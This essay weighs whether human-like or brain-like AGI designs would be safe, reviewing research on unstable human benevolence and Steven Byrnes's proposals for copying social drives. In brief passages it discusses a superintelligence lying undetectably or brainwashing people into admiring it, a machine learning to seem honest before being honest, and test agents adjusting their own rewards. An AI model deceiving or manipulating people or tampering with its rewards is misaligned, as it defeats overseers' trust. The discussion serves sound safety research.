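Nobody has a proof that any AGI design would be Friendly, or a useful bound on the chance that it would not. If a guarantee requires either one, the safety claim does not currently show that a human-like design is worse than any other. The claim that nobody *could* verify a human-like machine is also stronger than the evidence, which shows only that nobody knows how to.

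People who accept the Scary Idea would stop building AGI until someone has a design that meets the standard. *Bounded Alignment* instead proposes lowering the standard to behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, expecting no more of an AGI than of well-behaved people and trained animals. That standard is sensible for a neighbour, but much less reassuring for a machine with enormous power and thousands of copies. Neither position depends on whether the human mind is a worse template than the others.

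Two designs without a guarantee can still differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so we have to compare them by what the evidence leads us to expect. We have more evidence about human-like designs, because people have observed how human minds behave, including in positions of great power, for thousands of years. That evidence may or may not be reassuring.

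## How stable human goals and benevolence are

The safety argument assumes that human benevolence is unreliable. This is obvious in some sense, since some people commit murder, so the premise has to be more specific before evidence can help with it. If the problem is that a kind person's motives can change, an engineer who copied a human mind would have to protect the machine's motives. If people can act cruelly because of their situation even when their motives stay the same, the engineer would have to control the machine's circumstances. And if some people were never kind, the engineer would have to choose carefully whom to copy.

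### A drug that makes people gamble

Parkinson's disease reduces the brain's supply of dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and learning from rewards. Doctors treat it with levodopa, which the body converts to dopamine, or with dopamine agonists, drugs that activate dopamine receptors. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson’s Disease* (2019) describes "Ms. A", a conscientious woman in her fifties who allowed herself $40 for an occasional trip to a casino. A few months after she started taking the agonist pramipexole, the trips became longer and more frequent. Over the next two years she gambled away $1 million, some of it from the family business. She knew this was wrong and harmful but could not stop. Within two weeks of stopping the drug, she felt like her usual self.

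One patient proves little, but researchers have since interviewed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada for the DOMINION study. They found compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour or eating in 17.1 per cent of those taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9 per cent of the others. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* notes that the researchers picked patients at random from clinic visits and that a manufacturer supported the study.

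The difference doesn't prove that the drugs were responsible, because doctors had not assigned them at random. They tend to give agonists to younger patients, who are more prone to these disorders anyway. But later studies also found higher rates among patients who took agonists. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease* (Corvol and colleagues, 2018) followed 411 patients for about three years on average. The estimated five-year risk of developing a disorder was 52 per cent for people who had ever taken an agonist and 12 per cent for those who never had, according to the American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson’s Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018). Of the thirty patients with a disorder who stopped taking the drug, half no longer had the disorder after a year. In Luxembourg, *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse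 Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found rates of 15.4 per cent among patients taking agonists and 6.9 per cent among those not taking them, very close to the DOMINION figures.

Parkinson's disease itself doesn't seem to be the cause, since two studies found that these disorders were no more common in untreated patients than in healthy people. Corvol and colleagues also found a higher risk at higher doses, as did *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients. The DOMINION researchers did not find this link with dose, but the overall evidence that the drugs cause the disorders is strong.

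Agonists may have this effect partly by changing how people learn. Untreated patients learn normally from punishments but poorly from rewards, and agonists reverse this pattern. A gambler who learns a lot from each win and little from each loss will probably keep playing. The drug therefore seems to change how strongly a person learns from rewards and punishments without changing their moral beliefs. If asked at any point whether it was right to take money from the business, Ms. A would have said it was wrong.

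These studies are about self-control more than benevolence. Nothing suggests that Ms. A wanted to hurt her family, though the family business had to close. Most DOMINION patients taking an agonist had none of these disorders when researchers interviewed them. Still, the studies show that a modest change to one chemical system can overpower a decent person's other motives, and that the person may be unable to correct it even when they notice it.

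### Six patients who felt less guilt

Brain damage can change moral judgement too. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six patients with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that is necessary for normal social emotions. The patients had generally normal intelligence and could still state the rules of decent behaviour, but they showed far less empathy, embarrassment and guilt than most people. The study compared them with 12 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people.

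All participants judged 50 imaginary scenarios. The patients answered like the others on 18 that had nothing to do with morality and on 11 "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. They also answered like the others on eight personal dilemmas with an easy answer, such as whether to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it.

The patients were more willing than the healthy group to approve of the act in the other 13 dilemmas, in which someone could save several people by doing something horrible, such as smothering a baby. Their odds of approving were 4.7 times as high. If a healthy person has a 30 per cent chance of approving of some act, a patient's chance would be about 67 per cent.

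The study gives good reason to think that such damage can change judgement, but six patients are too few to show precisely how much or how often. The difference from the healthy group only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. However, in all 13 dilemmas, a larger share of the patients approved than of either comparison group, and other teams have since found the same tendency. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists several such studies of patients with this damage, with head injuries or with dementia affecting the frontal lobes. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the opposite change in patients with hippocampal damage, who were less willing than healthy people to harm one person to save others.

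It is less clear that the six patients had become worse people. Some moral philosophers without brain damage would give the same answers. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, and nobody knows what the patients would do if they faced one in real life. *The role of social cognition in decision making* notes that when patients with this damage played a game for real money, they were more likely than other people to turn down an unfair offer, although this left them with nothing. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled anger.

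The patients' answers should still worry anyone who hopes to test a human-like AGI by asking it moral questions. On 37 of the 50 scenarios, their answers were indistinguishable from those of healthy people, so a tester who used only those scenarios would have concluded that the patients' moral judgment had not changed.

### Defending the opposite opinion

People may also know less about their own moral views than they think. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a questionnaire on a clipboard. On a scale from 1 to 9, half rated their agreement with general moral principles and half with statements about issues then in the Swedish news. The experimenter then asked them to turn back to the first page, read three of their answers aloud and explain them. By then, a slip of paper had stuck to the back of the clipboard,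 exposing a new set of statements, two of which meant the opposite of the originals. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that they should.

Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged participants' defences of the reversed ones, and 53 per cent of participants had argued unequivocally against their original view at least once. Hall and colleagues left out neutral answers, and people missed 31 per cent of the reversals even when they had chosen 1 or 9, so a lack of real opinions does not fully explain the result. People who said they had strong moral opinions noticed no more reversals than others. Politically active people noticed more reversals on current issues, which they had presumably thought about more.

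Some of these people may have noticed the change and kept quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment in which 64 people chose between pictures. The researchers sometimes swapped the chosen picture for the rejected one and measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened after a swap whether or not the person mentioned it, and people often admitted later that they had noticed. The researchers conclude that people notice such swaps more often than earlier experiments suggested.

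This is a good reason to distrust the most dramatic reading of Hall and colleagues' results, but it isn't conclusive, because choosing a photograph is not much like judging a war, and hardly any of their participants claimed afterwards to have noticed something wrong. Whether or not people noticed, a sincere-sounding explanation was poor evidence of what they had thought five minutes earlier. Those who didn't notice were wrong about their own views, and any who did were arguing for something they didn't believe, apparently to avoid correcting an experimenter.

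The experiment shows much less about whether people's goals are stable. Hall and colleagues told everyone about the trick at the end, so they could not tell whether the new opinions would have lasted. The answers also had no consequences for the participants. A parent who misremembers their view on surveillance will still want their children to be safe.

### How far people went for Milgram

The most famous evidence that decent people do terrible things comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments of 1961 and 1962, mostly at Yale. An experimenter told each volunteer to give another person, the "learner", an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to raise the voltage each time. The learner was an actor, and the shocks were fake. In the standard version, 25 of 40 volunteers went on to the maximum of 450 volts, even after the learner had screamed and then fallen silent.

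Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment, though textbooks usually concentrate on a few. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 in which obeying meant going to 450 volts. Of the 740 participants, 43.6 per cent did so, but the rate varied widely between versions.

| Version of the experiment | People who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else gave the shocks while the participant read out the questions | 37 of 40 |
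| Standard version | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant held the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter left the participant to continue alone | 9 of 40 |
| Two other "teachers" refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Participant chose the voltage | 1 of 40 |

In the last row, where nobody told participants to increase the shocks, 39 out of 40 did not give the maximum shock. Most were evidently not looking for an excuse to hurt someone. But how decently they behaved depended a good deal on who else was there and what those people wanted.

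Researchers can no longer repeat the full procedure because it would distress participants too much. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, therefore stopped at 150 volts, where the learner first protests. In the version Burger copied, 82.5 per cent of Milgram's participants had gone past this point, and 79 per cent of those had continued to the end. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that 70 per cent of Burger's 70 participants were willing to continue. If 79 per cent of these had also gone to the end, the final rate would have been

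0.70 × 0.79 ≈ 0.55,

compared with Milgram's 65 per cent. That is an estimate, since nobody saw them do it. In the standard role in a more recent experiment by Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, 36 of 40 people pressed every switch up to 150 volts. The early part of Milgram's result has held up well.

The meaning of Milgram's results is more doubtful. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, found an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. It showed that in 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed the shocks were painful gave weaker ones on average than people who had doubts. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) also describes recordings of 91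 conversations held right after the sessions, in which most of the obedient participants said they had continued because they believed the learner was not really being harmed.

Some participants who said they doubted the shocks were real were probably telling the truth, but anyone who thought they had given a stranger 450 volts would have an obvious reason to claim they never believed it. Disbelief also doesn't explain why many more people went to the end when someone else gave the shocks. Still, if doubters went further than believers, the headline figures exaggerate how many people will knowingly torture a stranger when asked.

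Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, suspects that psychologists have exaggerated human wickedness more generally. Milgram adjusted his procedure until it produced high rates of obedience, and edited the teaching film to play down resistance. Lönnqvist also counted pages in three introductory textbooks and found about four times as much space given to topics such as prejudice, conformity and aggression as to helping and cooperation. Three textbooks are a small sample, and it is partly speculative to explain the imbalance, as Lönnqvist does, by saying that gloomy findings attract attention and give experts something to correct. Even so, textbooks probably overrepresent the evidence against human nature.

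Milgram's experiments show that the same population can look almost entirely cruel or almost entirely kind, depending on the instructions. He also used different people in each version, so the results cannot show that any one person's behaviour changed. Still, if a machine were copied from an ordinary participant, its behaviour towards third parties might depend heavily on who was giving the orders.

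### What power does

Power matters most for the safety claim, because the worry is that a kind mind will become much more powerful than everyone else, but the best-known experiments are weakest on this point. In the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, Philip Zimbardo assigned students to be guards or prisoners, and the guards became cruel. Zimbardo presented this as a natural result of the role. Lönnqvist describes archival evidence that the researchers had coached the guards to create fear and a sense of powerlessness, down to details such as blindfolds and strip searches. In the later BBC Prison Study, nobody coached the guards, and coercion did not take hold.

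Experiments that briefly make people feel powerful have also replicated poorly. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that people who held an expansive pose for a couple of minutes took more risks and had higher testosterone. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with 200 people, who felt more powerful but showed no change in hormones or risk-taking. Another well-known finding was that people who remember having power over someone become worse at seeing another person's point of view. It failed to replicate in *Many Labs 3* (2016), a joint project by about 20 laboratories.

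Experiments with real money are more convincing. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let some participants decide how much money they and their followers would receive. Leaders could take more for themselves at the group's expense, and in an experiment with 478 people, those with more followers or more freedom in dividing the money did so more often. In a second experiment, with 240 people, leaders made repeated decisions. Those who scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. These results are quite close to what the safety claim predicts, though the sums were small and the power lasted only one session.

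Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig (2014), in *The Private Returns to Public Office*, studied much greater power. Candidates in Indian elections have to disclose their wealth, so the economists could compare winners with runners-up, including in very close races where luck probably decided the result. Such races are about as near as researchers can get to assigning high office at random. The winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster, mainly because of politicians who became ministers. Some of the extra growth may have been legal, and people who run for office are not typical.

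These results make it likely that power leads some people to serve themselves, but not that it reliably turns kind people into tyrants. There is less evidence than the popularity of Lord Acton's saying about power and corruption might suggest. Yudkowsky's story about would-be chiefs is more specific, since it requires people who sincerely mean to serve others and then don't. Testing it would mean measuring the same people's sincerity before they took office and their conduct afterwards. Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment is only a small step towards that.

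### Psychopaths and kidney donors

Some people are much kinder than others to begin with. Psychopathy is a combination of callousness, lack of remorse and antisocial behaviour, and perhaps one adult in a hundred has it severely. People who give a kidney to a stranger are at the other extreme. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a paper mainly about children who become vegetarians, cites an estimate of about 4,000 such donations in the United States between 2001 and 2022, or fewer than 200 a year.

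In 2014, Abigail Marsh and colleagues compared 19 of these donors with 20 other people. The donors had a larger right amygdala, a brain structure that helps process fear, even after allowing for overall brain size, and they responded more strongly to frightened faces. *Psychopathy to Altruism* contrasts this with research on psychopaths, who tend to have a smaller amygdala and weaker responses to other people's emotions. *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* describes a later brain-scanning experiment in which people watched a stranger waiting for pain and also waited for it themselves. In some brain regions, the donors' responses to the two situations were more alike than other people's.

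These differences are consistent with one another, but the groups are small, and a difference in size does not show what caused what. A lifetime of paying attention to other people's distress might change the amygdala, or something else might affect both the amygdala and that attention. Most people with a large amygdala also never donate a kidney.

Donors' moral opinions are less unusual than their behaviour. In *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, a preregistered study, Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022) compared 61 donors with 58 similar people. The donors cared more about harm and were more inclined to value everyone's welfare equally. They were no more in favour of harming one person to help several than the comparison group was, so their altruism is different from the "utilitarian" answers of Koenigs and colleagues' patients. The researchers had also expected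 the two groups to differ in basic values, such as how much they cared about power, security or other people's welfare, but found no difference.

Psychopaths and kidney donors both have human brains, so copying human architecture is not enough to guarantee Friendliness. Developers would have a better chance if they could choose which human to copy, or find out what makes the donors different and build more of it. But donating a kidney is evidence of how someone behaves as an ordinary citizen, and no researcher has studied what donors do with absolute power.

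### Most people, most of the time

In ordinary experience, however, people stay much the same and rarely do anything terrible. Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio (2000) combined 152 studies that measured people's personality traits at least twice. They calculated how well people kept their rank relative to one another over about seven years, with 1 meaning that everyone kept the same rank. The figure rose from about 0.3 in childhood to about 0.74 between the ages of 50 and 70. Studies of adults' basic values have also found considerable stability over several years.

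People may change much more over a whole lifetime. Mathew Harris and colleagues (2016) reassessed 174 Scots at age 77 whose teachers had rated their characters at 14. The two sets of ratings were almost uncorrelated. This may be partly because different people did the rating. Even so, the correlation of 0.74 over seven years leaves room for a good deal of change over sixty.

Serious violence is rare, and a small share of people commit most of it. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimates that the world had 5.8 homicides per 100,000 people in 2021. Örjan Falk and colleagues (2014) examined records for about 2.4 million people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980. Fewer than 4 per cent had a conviction for violent crime, and 1 per cent of the population accounted for 63 per cent of all such convictions. Convictions miss a lot of violence, especially at home, but they would have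 to miss an extraordinary amount to overturn these conclusions.

This is good evidence about people who live among police, neighbours and relatives and who would suffer if they were caught doing wrong. It can't show how much of their good behaviour comes from kindness and how much from these checks. Milgram's results for participants who chose the voltage themselves suggest that a fair amount comes from kindness, or at least from a reluctance to hurt people.

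### From people to a human-like AGI

Whether human benevolence is reliable enough therefore depends on what people need it for. The evidence is mostly reassuring for someone choosing a babysitter, but it can't support a guarantee of benevolence, because a single counterexample such as Ms. A rules that out.

The worldwide murder rate would be much less reassuring in a machine. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a human-like AGI at a thousand times the speed of human thought. In one year, the copies would accumulate 10 million years of experience. If they killed at the worldwide rate per year of experience, they would kill about 580 people. A real AGI might be far gentler or far more dangerous than that, and its failures might cluster, because all the copies might give in to the same temptation in the same week.

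The findings about drugs and brain damage support the safety claim less than they seem to. They show that a person's goals depend on physical machinery, but so would any machine's. Jonas and Kording could stop a chip from running Donkey Kong by disabling one transistor, which is no reason to think chips are a bad template for games consoles. A human-like AGI on a computer would never have a stroke or need pramipexole. Its makers could also back up the parts that control its motives and check every hour that the running version still matched the backup, which no neurologist can do for a patient. That check would be harder if the same parts also had to change as the machine learned.

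The comparison with drugs becomes more serious if the AGI can edit itself. Ms. A took pramipexole because it helped her move, and a machine might also have a good reason to make a change that damaged its motives. But research on patients can't show whether other designs would be less vulnerable to this.

No study has examined a mind that is copied, sped up, free of all checks or able to edit itself. An AGI running a thousand times faster than a person would get through the 63 years of the Scottish study in about 23 days. The leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' experiments went back afterwards to living among people as strong as they were. Applying any of these results to AGI is an extrapolation, as much for optimists who cite low murder rates as for pessimists who cite Milgram.

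Better studies of people could narrow the gap a little. Researchers could choose committee members by lot, give them control of real budgets for several years, and vary how much control they had and how closely anyone watched them. They would measure the conduct of both the people chosen and those not chosen before, during and after that period. If misconduct kept rising with each increase in power, that would support the safety claim. If it levelled off, or came mostly from people who had behaved badly beforehand, careful selection would look more promising. Neurologists could similarly test patients' generosity and honesty with real money before and after they start taking an agonist.

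Engineers could go further with experiments on machines by building a limited AI agent with human-like social motives and starting hundreds of copies from the same saved state. Some copies would run for much longer than others, some would have no supervisor, and some could adjust their own rewards. The engineers would give all of them the same opportunities to help or exploit others, without revealing that it was a test. If copies drifted further from the original the longer they ran, that would suggest their benevolence was unstable. If copies noticed a change in their own motives and undid it, that would be better evidence of stable benevolence than anything psychologists have yet found in people, at least for agents this limited.

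## Whether human social motives should be copied

Human benevolence is too unreliable to guarantee safety. That counts against the human mind as a template only if a machine built like it would have the same faults and some other design would do better. There is also a serious argument for copying human motives despite their faults. Billions of people show that general intelligence and concern for others can exist in one mind, and no other design is known to combine them.

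The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a version of this argument in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). He argues that if people can do things that lead to a good future, then sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too, and that if people can't, the future will be bad whatever anyone builds. This shows that copying human social motives might work, but gives little indication of how likely it is to work. People can also do things that lead to a terrible future, and a great deal depends on how human-like the AGIs are.

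### Drives before upbringing

Jilk, Herd and colleagues (2017) defended copying human social motives in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*. A neuromorphic AGI is a kind of brain-like AGI that engineers build by working out the brain's essential computations and imitating them. Jilk and colleagues argued that reasoning from human psychology, which is usually a mistake with AI, as Yudkowsky warned, is appropriate for a machine that works like a person. They proposed giving the machine basic social drives, such as a wish for company and an urge to care for others, and raising it among people who treat it well. Such drives come before concepts and language. For example, being held calms a baby long before it knows what a person is.

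Upbringing can only work on social drives that are already there. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes points out that people have sometimes raised a wolf or a chimpanzee from birth as a loved member of the family, and that this often ends in terrible injuries. This is a good reason to doubt that love alone would make an AGI kind. Upbringing still makes a difference, since people from different cultures grow up with different ideas of a good life. But a brain-like AGI would go on learning after its makers deployed it. Byrnes compares it to a child who moves to a distant city and finds that new habits suit them better than the ones their parents taught.

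Jilk and colleagues also wanted AI to have drives that can be satisfied, as hunger can. A machine that lost interest in a reward once it had enough would have less reason to pursue one goal to extremes. This would probably help, but less than it seems to. A person who has just eaten may still stockpile food in case it runs out next year, and a very capable machine could similarly go to great lengths to secure its future rewards.

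Their most important suggestion was that a brain-like machine may need social drives to become intelligent at all. If so, nobody could build a brain-like AGI that was both intelligent and indifferent to people. Byrnes disagrees, because some sociopaths understand the world well while apparently lacking many of the usual social instincts. Both sides may be partly right. A young mind may need a drive to pay attention to faces and voices in order to learn language, and Byrnes thinks that AGIs may need something similar. But someone can pay close attention to people while caring very little about them, as a confidence trickster does.

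### A learner and its rewards

Byrnes has the most detailed proposal for copying human social motives. It rests on a model of the brain set out in *Two subsystems*, part of a series he revised in January 2026. In this model, more than 90 per cent of the brain, including the cortex and hippocampus, learns from scratch. Its first outputs are useless, perhaps a random twitch, but they improve with experience. This is close to Cannell's view of the brain as a universal learner. The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely hard-wired by the genes. It runs reflexes and sends the learning part the rewards that determine what that part learns to do. A squirrel's cortex and a person's may learn in similar ways, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while the person's rewards gaining the respect of others.

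The model gives a reason for a feature of the brain that the neuroscientist David Linden cited as a sign of evolution's lack of foresight. People and mice process what they see twice, once in the visual cortex and once in a part of the brainstem called the superior colliculus. Byrnes thinks an engineer should copy this duplication. A mouse has to run when a dark shape grows larger overhead, because it may be a hawk, and the mouse can't safely learn this by trial and error. The genes can't connect the visual cortex to the running reflex, because the cortex learns from scratch and nobody can know in advance which of its neurons will come to represent hawks. They can connect the reflex to the superior colliculus, which is hard-wired.

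Kindness is much harder to hard-wire than running from hawks, because the hypothalamus and brainstem contain no concept of a friend or a promise. According to Byrnes, the learning part of the brain forms concepts of emotions by modelling the person's own emotions. The hard-wired part uses its direct information about the state of the body to match these learned patterns to feelings. When the same patterns become active while the person thinks about someone else, the hard-wired part can respond with a reward or a punishment. Byrnes uses this mechanism to explain four social drives.

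| Drive | What it makes pleasant | Should an AGI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy Reward | A friend's happiness | Yes |
| Approval Reward | A friend's good opinion | Yes |
| Schadenfreude Reward | An enemy's suffering | No |
| Provocation Reward | An enemy's annoyance | No |

Sympathy Reward would be dangerous by itself. A machine driven only to make people feel good might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip. Byrnes relies on Approval Reward to prevent this. In people, it develops into pride, respect for what others want and a self-image as a decent person, who would not drug others by force.

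The trouble with Approval Reward is that people may behave well partly because others might catch them behaving badly. Byrnes reports that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed. A superintelligence might be able to tell lies that nobody could discover, and if it simply craved admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it. But Byrnes also says he hates the idea of being caught in a lie that the other person would not mind, and that he will happily annoy someone by disagreeing when he is sure he is right. He concludes that pride matters more than the fear of being caught, and that some motives of this kind could survive an extreme imbalance of power, though only if they develop in the right way. One man's introspection is weak support for this, because he may be wrong about his own motives and has never been in a position where nobody could catch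 him.

Byrnes describes two ways someone might become a proud wine expert. He might admire people who know about wine and want to impress them, or he might love the taste, come to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then take pride in resembling them. A machine might come to value honesty in either way. If it wanted a particular person's approval, it would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because seeming honest earns the approval. Byrnes would rather start with a machine that hates being confused and loves to understand things. It might then come to admire people who share true ideas clearly, and take pride in doing so too.

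He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" and proposes that it advise people on how to protect themselves from dangerous AI. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but likes every other plan even less. He admits that he would never have thought of such an indirect route to honesty without the human example, which is a good reason to study human motives whether or not engineers copy them. The indirectness is also a concern, because an indirect mechanism can fail in more ways when a machine gains new powers or changes its own code.

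Byrnes therefore still considers the problem open. Another part of his series, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, reports good progress in working out how social instincts operate but says there is "tons more work to do". Nobody has a complete model of human emotions. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone agrees with Byrnes that some of the most useful ideas for AI safety will come from this area, but that is a prediction about future research.

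Even a complete model would not solve what Byrnes calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose a child learns that it is wrong to open other people's letters. If the lesson never changes, the adult may see nothing wrong with reading their e-mail. If it keeps changing in response to what gets the adult into trouble, the adult may learn that reading e-mail is fine as long as nobody finds out. People get by with a mixture of fixed and changing reactions, but a machine that invents new technologies every week would face such cases much more often. Byrnes finds both fixed and continually changing reactions unacceptable, and has not found a workable compromise.

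### Copying only the good parts

Few people who want to copy human motives want to copy all of them. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) note that humans fight wars, favour those close to them and are easy to manipulate, and that a naive copy of the brain would reproduce these weaknesses along with its strengths. Copying an exemplary person such as Gandhi would not solve the problem, because it raises hard questions about identity and values. The researchers propose identifying particular good properties of the brain and reproducing only those. Examples include robust perception, the capacity to co-operate and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others think and want.

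This is sensible, but some of these properties make a machine more capable without making it kinder. Theory of mind, for example, helps a nurse comfort a patient, but it also helps a swindler choose a victim. Mineault and colleagues review eight research programmes, and the closest to Byrnes's is the attempt to infer the brain's reward functions. One method they list is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour alone can't identify those goals. Brain recordings would add information, but somebody would still have to decide which signals are worth copying.

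Selective copying also assumes that engineers can separate the good traits from the bad ones. Byrnes thinks this is partly true. In his current understanding, the circuit behind compassion for friends is separable from the one behind spite, so engineers could remove spite and raise compassion beyond the human range. He expects side effects, which might have workarounds, and warns that other good and bad drives may be "profoundly inextricable". He notes that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that direct aggression and others that direct parenting. This is fairly good evidence that animals can have separate machinery for care and for hostility.

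Empathy and favouring one's own group are a harder pair to separate. Parenting is a form of care, but it is also an extreme form of favouritism, since most parents do far more for their own child than for a stranger's. Suppose that a mind gets a reward of

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

where f is how much better an action makes each person feel and w is how much the mind cares about that person. Let w be 1 for a friend, 0.1 for a stranger and −0.5 for an enemy. A hospital AGI with such a mind has one nurse free for an hour. The nurse could sit with a long-standing patient whom the AGI regards as a friend, and who would feel better by 5, or treat ten new patients, each of whom would feel better by 4. The friend is worth 5 × 1 = 5 and the ten strangers are worth 10 × 4 × 0.1 = 4, so the AGI sends the nurse to the friend.

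Removing spite would change the −0.5 to zero, but it would not help the ten patients, because the AGI was never hostile to them. To remove the favouritism, engineers would have to give everyone the same weight, and then decide who counts as "everyone". Byrnes calls this the problem of the moral circle. He thinks people have innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of moving that reliably respond to relatives but not to bacteria, and that culture and temperament settle cases such as flies. An AGI whose detectors were too narrow might be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria. If they were too broad, it might spend large sums on the welfare of teddy bears.

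To show that engineers can copy empathy without favouritism, neuroscientists would have to find the signal that marks someone as "one of us" and show that it is separate from the mechanisms that produce sympathy. They could test this by changing the signal in an animal. If the animal began to help strangers as readily as companions, without helping companions less, the two traits would look separable. If it stopped helping anyone, favouritism might be part of how empathy works. One such result would not be enough, because disabling a shared part can affect one behaviour and spare another, as the experiments on the microprocessor showed.

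They would also have to make the change early in life, because an adult whose favouritism disappears has already learned from it for years and might stay kind out of habit. Byrnes suggests that people come to admire compassion partly because they enjoy the company of those who are compassionate towards them and the people they care about. A mind that never had favourites might not learn to admire compassion this way. The researchers would therefore need to follow altered animals from infancy to old age, under scarcity as well as plenty, and their findings would still be about mice or monkeys rather than people.

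Nobody has done all this for any pair of human motives. Amormino and colleagues found that the kidney donors they studied were more inclined than others to value everyone's welfare equally. This is an encouraging sign that a human brain can combine strong concern for others with weaker favouritism, but it doesn't show that an engineer could produce that combination by adjusting one circuit. It is therefore too early to say whether engineers could leave human faults out of a machine.

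### Kindness as an accident

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that kindness would appear in a machine. *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. Our ancestors needed to predict friends and rivals, whose brains were too complicated to model from scratch. But they had the same kind of brain themselves and could use it to imagine being the other person. This imagining was not perfectly separate from their own feelings, so they felt some of the other person's pain. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a "glorious accident" and offer the story as a decent guess, probably simpler than the truth.

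An AI that learns from text or from artificial tasks can't take the same shortcut, because it has no human body or brain to draw on. It has to model people from the outside, as a zoologist might model an octopus. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to predict pain without feeling any. They compare expecting kindness from such a machine to expecting a robot arm to be full of blood. Human arms need blood for good reasons, but those reasons mostly have to do with what could easily evolve.

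They think culture added further accidents. In their reading of history, the belief that God had made all people equal helped end slavery, and nobody knows whether people would have ended it otherwise. A different species would have reacted differently to the same events, so giving a machine our history and our books would not necessarily give it our values. They also see the wide variety of human values as a bad sign, because an engineer wants a process that gives the same result every time.

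This argument is strong against anyone who expects kindness to come with intelligence, but much weaker against Byrnes, who also expects a brain-like AGI to be callous unless its makers deliberately give it other drives. Engineers can reproduce an accident once they understand it. Penicillin was discovered because a stray mould grew in a dish, and factories now make it by the tonne. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the wince, their explanation is also a clue about what to copy.

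The clue creates a difficulty, however. Byrnes considers giving an AGI human-like emotions of its own, which might reproduce the shortcut. But he currently leans towards letting it learn about emotions by watching people, then having programmers find and label the concepts it forms. That AGI's sympathy would be attached to a model of emotions it had learned only by observation, as a zoologist learns about animals. This might work, but human experience would be a poorer guide to it, because no person has ever cared about others in that way.

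### Near copies and exact copies

If an AGI were exactly like a person, its makers could predict its behaviour by looking at people. Byrnes calls this the easy and reliable kind of safety argument, but says nobody will be able to use it. The machine would have no human childhood and might have ten times as many neurons as a human skull can hold, and its makers would probably understand only part of the machinery. He suggests they might realistically hope to copy the 20 per cent of the social circuitry that produces 80 per cent of human social behaviour. They would then need the hard kind of argument, a detailed theory of how drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions. That theory would fill a textbook, and nobody has written it yet.

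The circuitry missing from a partial copy of human social motives might be unimportant, or it might restrain the rest. If it does restrain the rest, the makers might not discover the omission until the machine is in a situation where that restraint is needed. Yudkowsky had the same worry in 2001 about copying selfishness without the instincts that restrain it. The danger is greatest for a machine that behaves well in ordinary conditions, because its makers would have no obvious reason to look for what they had left out.

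Whole brain emulation seems to avoid this danger by copying everything. An emulation of a kind and sensible person would have that person's spite, but also whatever kept it in check, and nobody would need to understand how. Its makers could choose someone with decades of good conduct. If the emulation was accurate, people would have better reasons to trust it than to trust any other human-like design.

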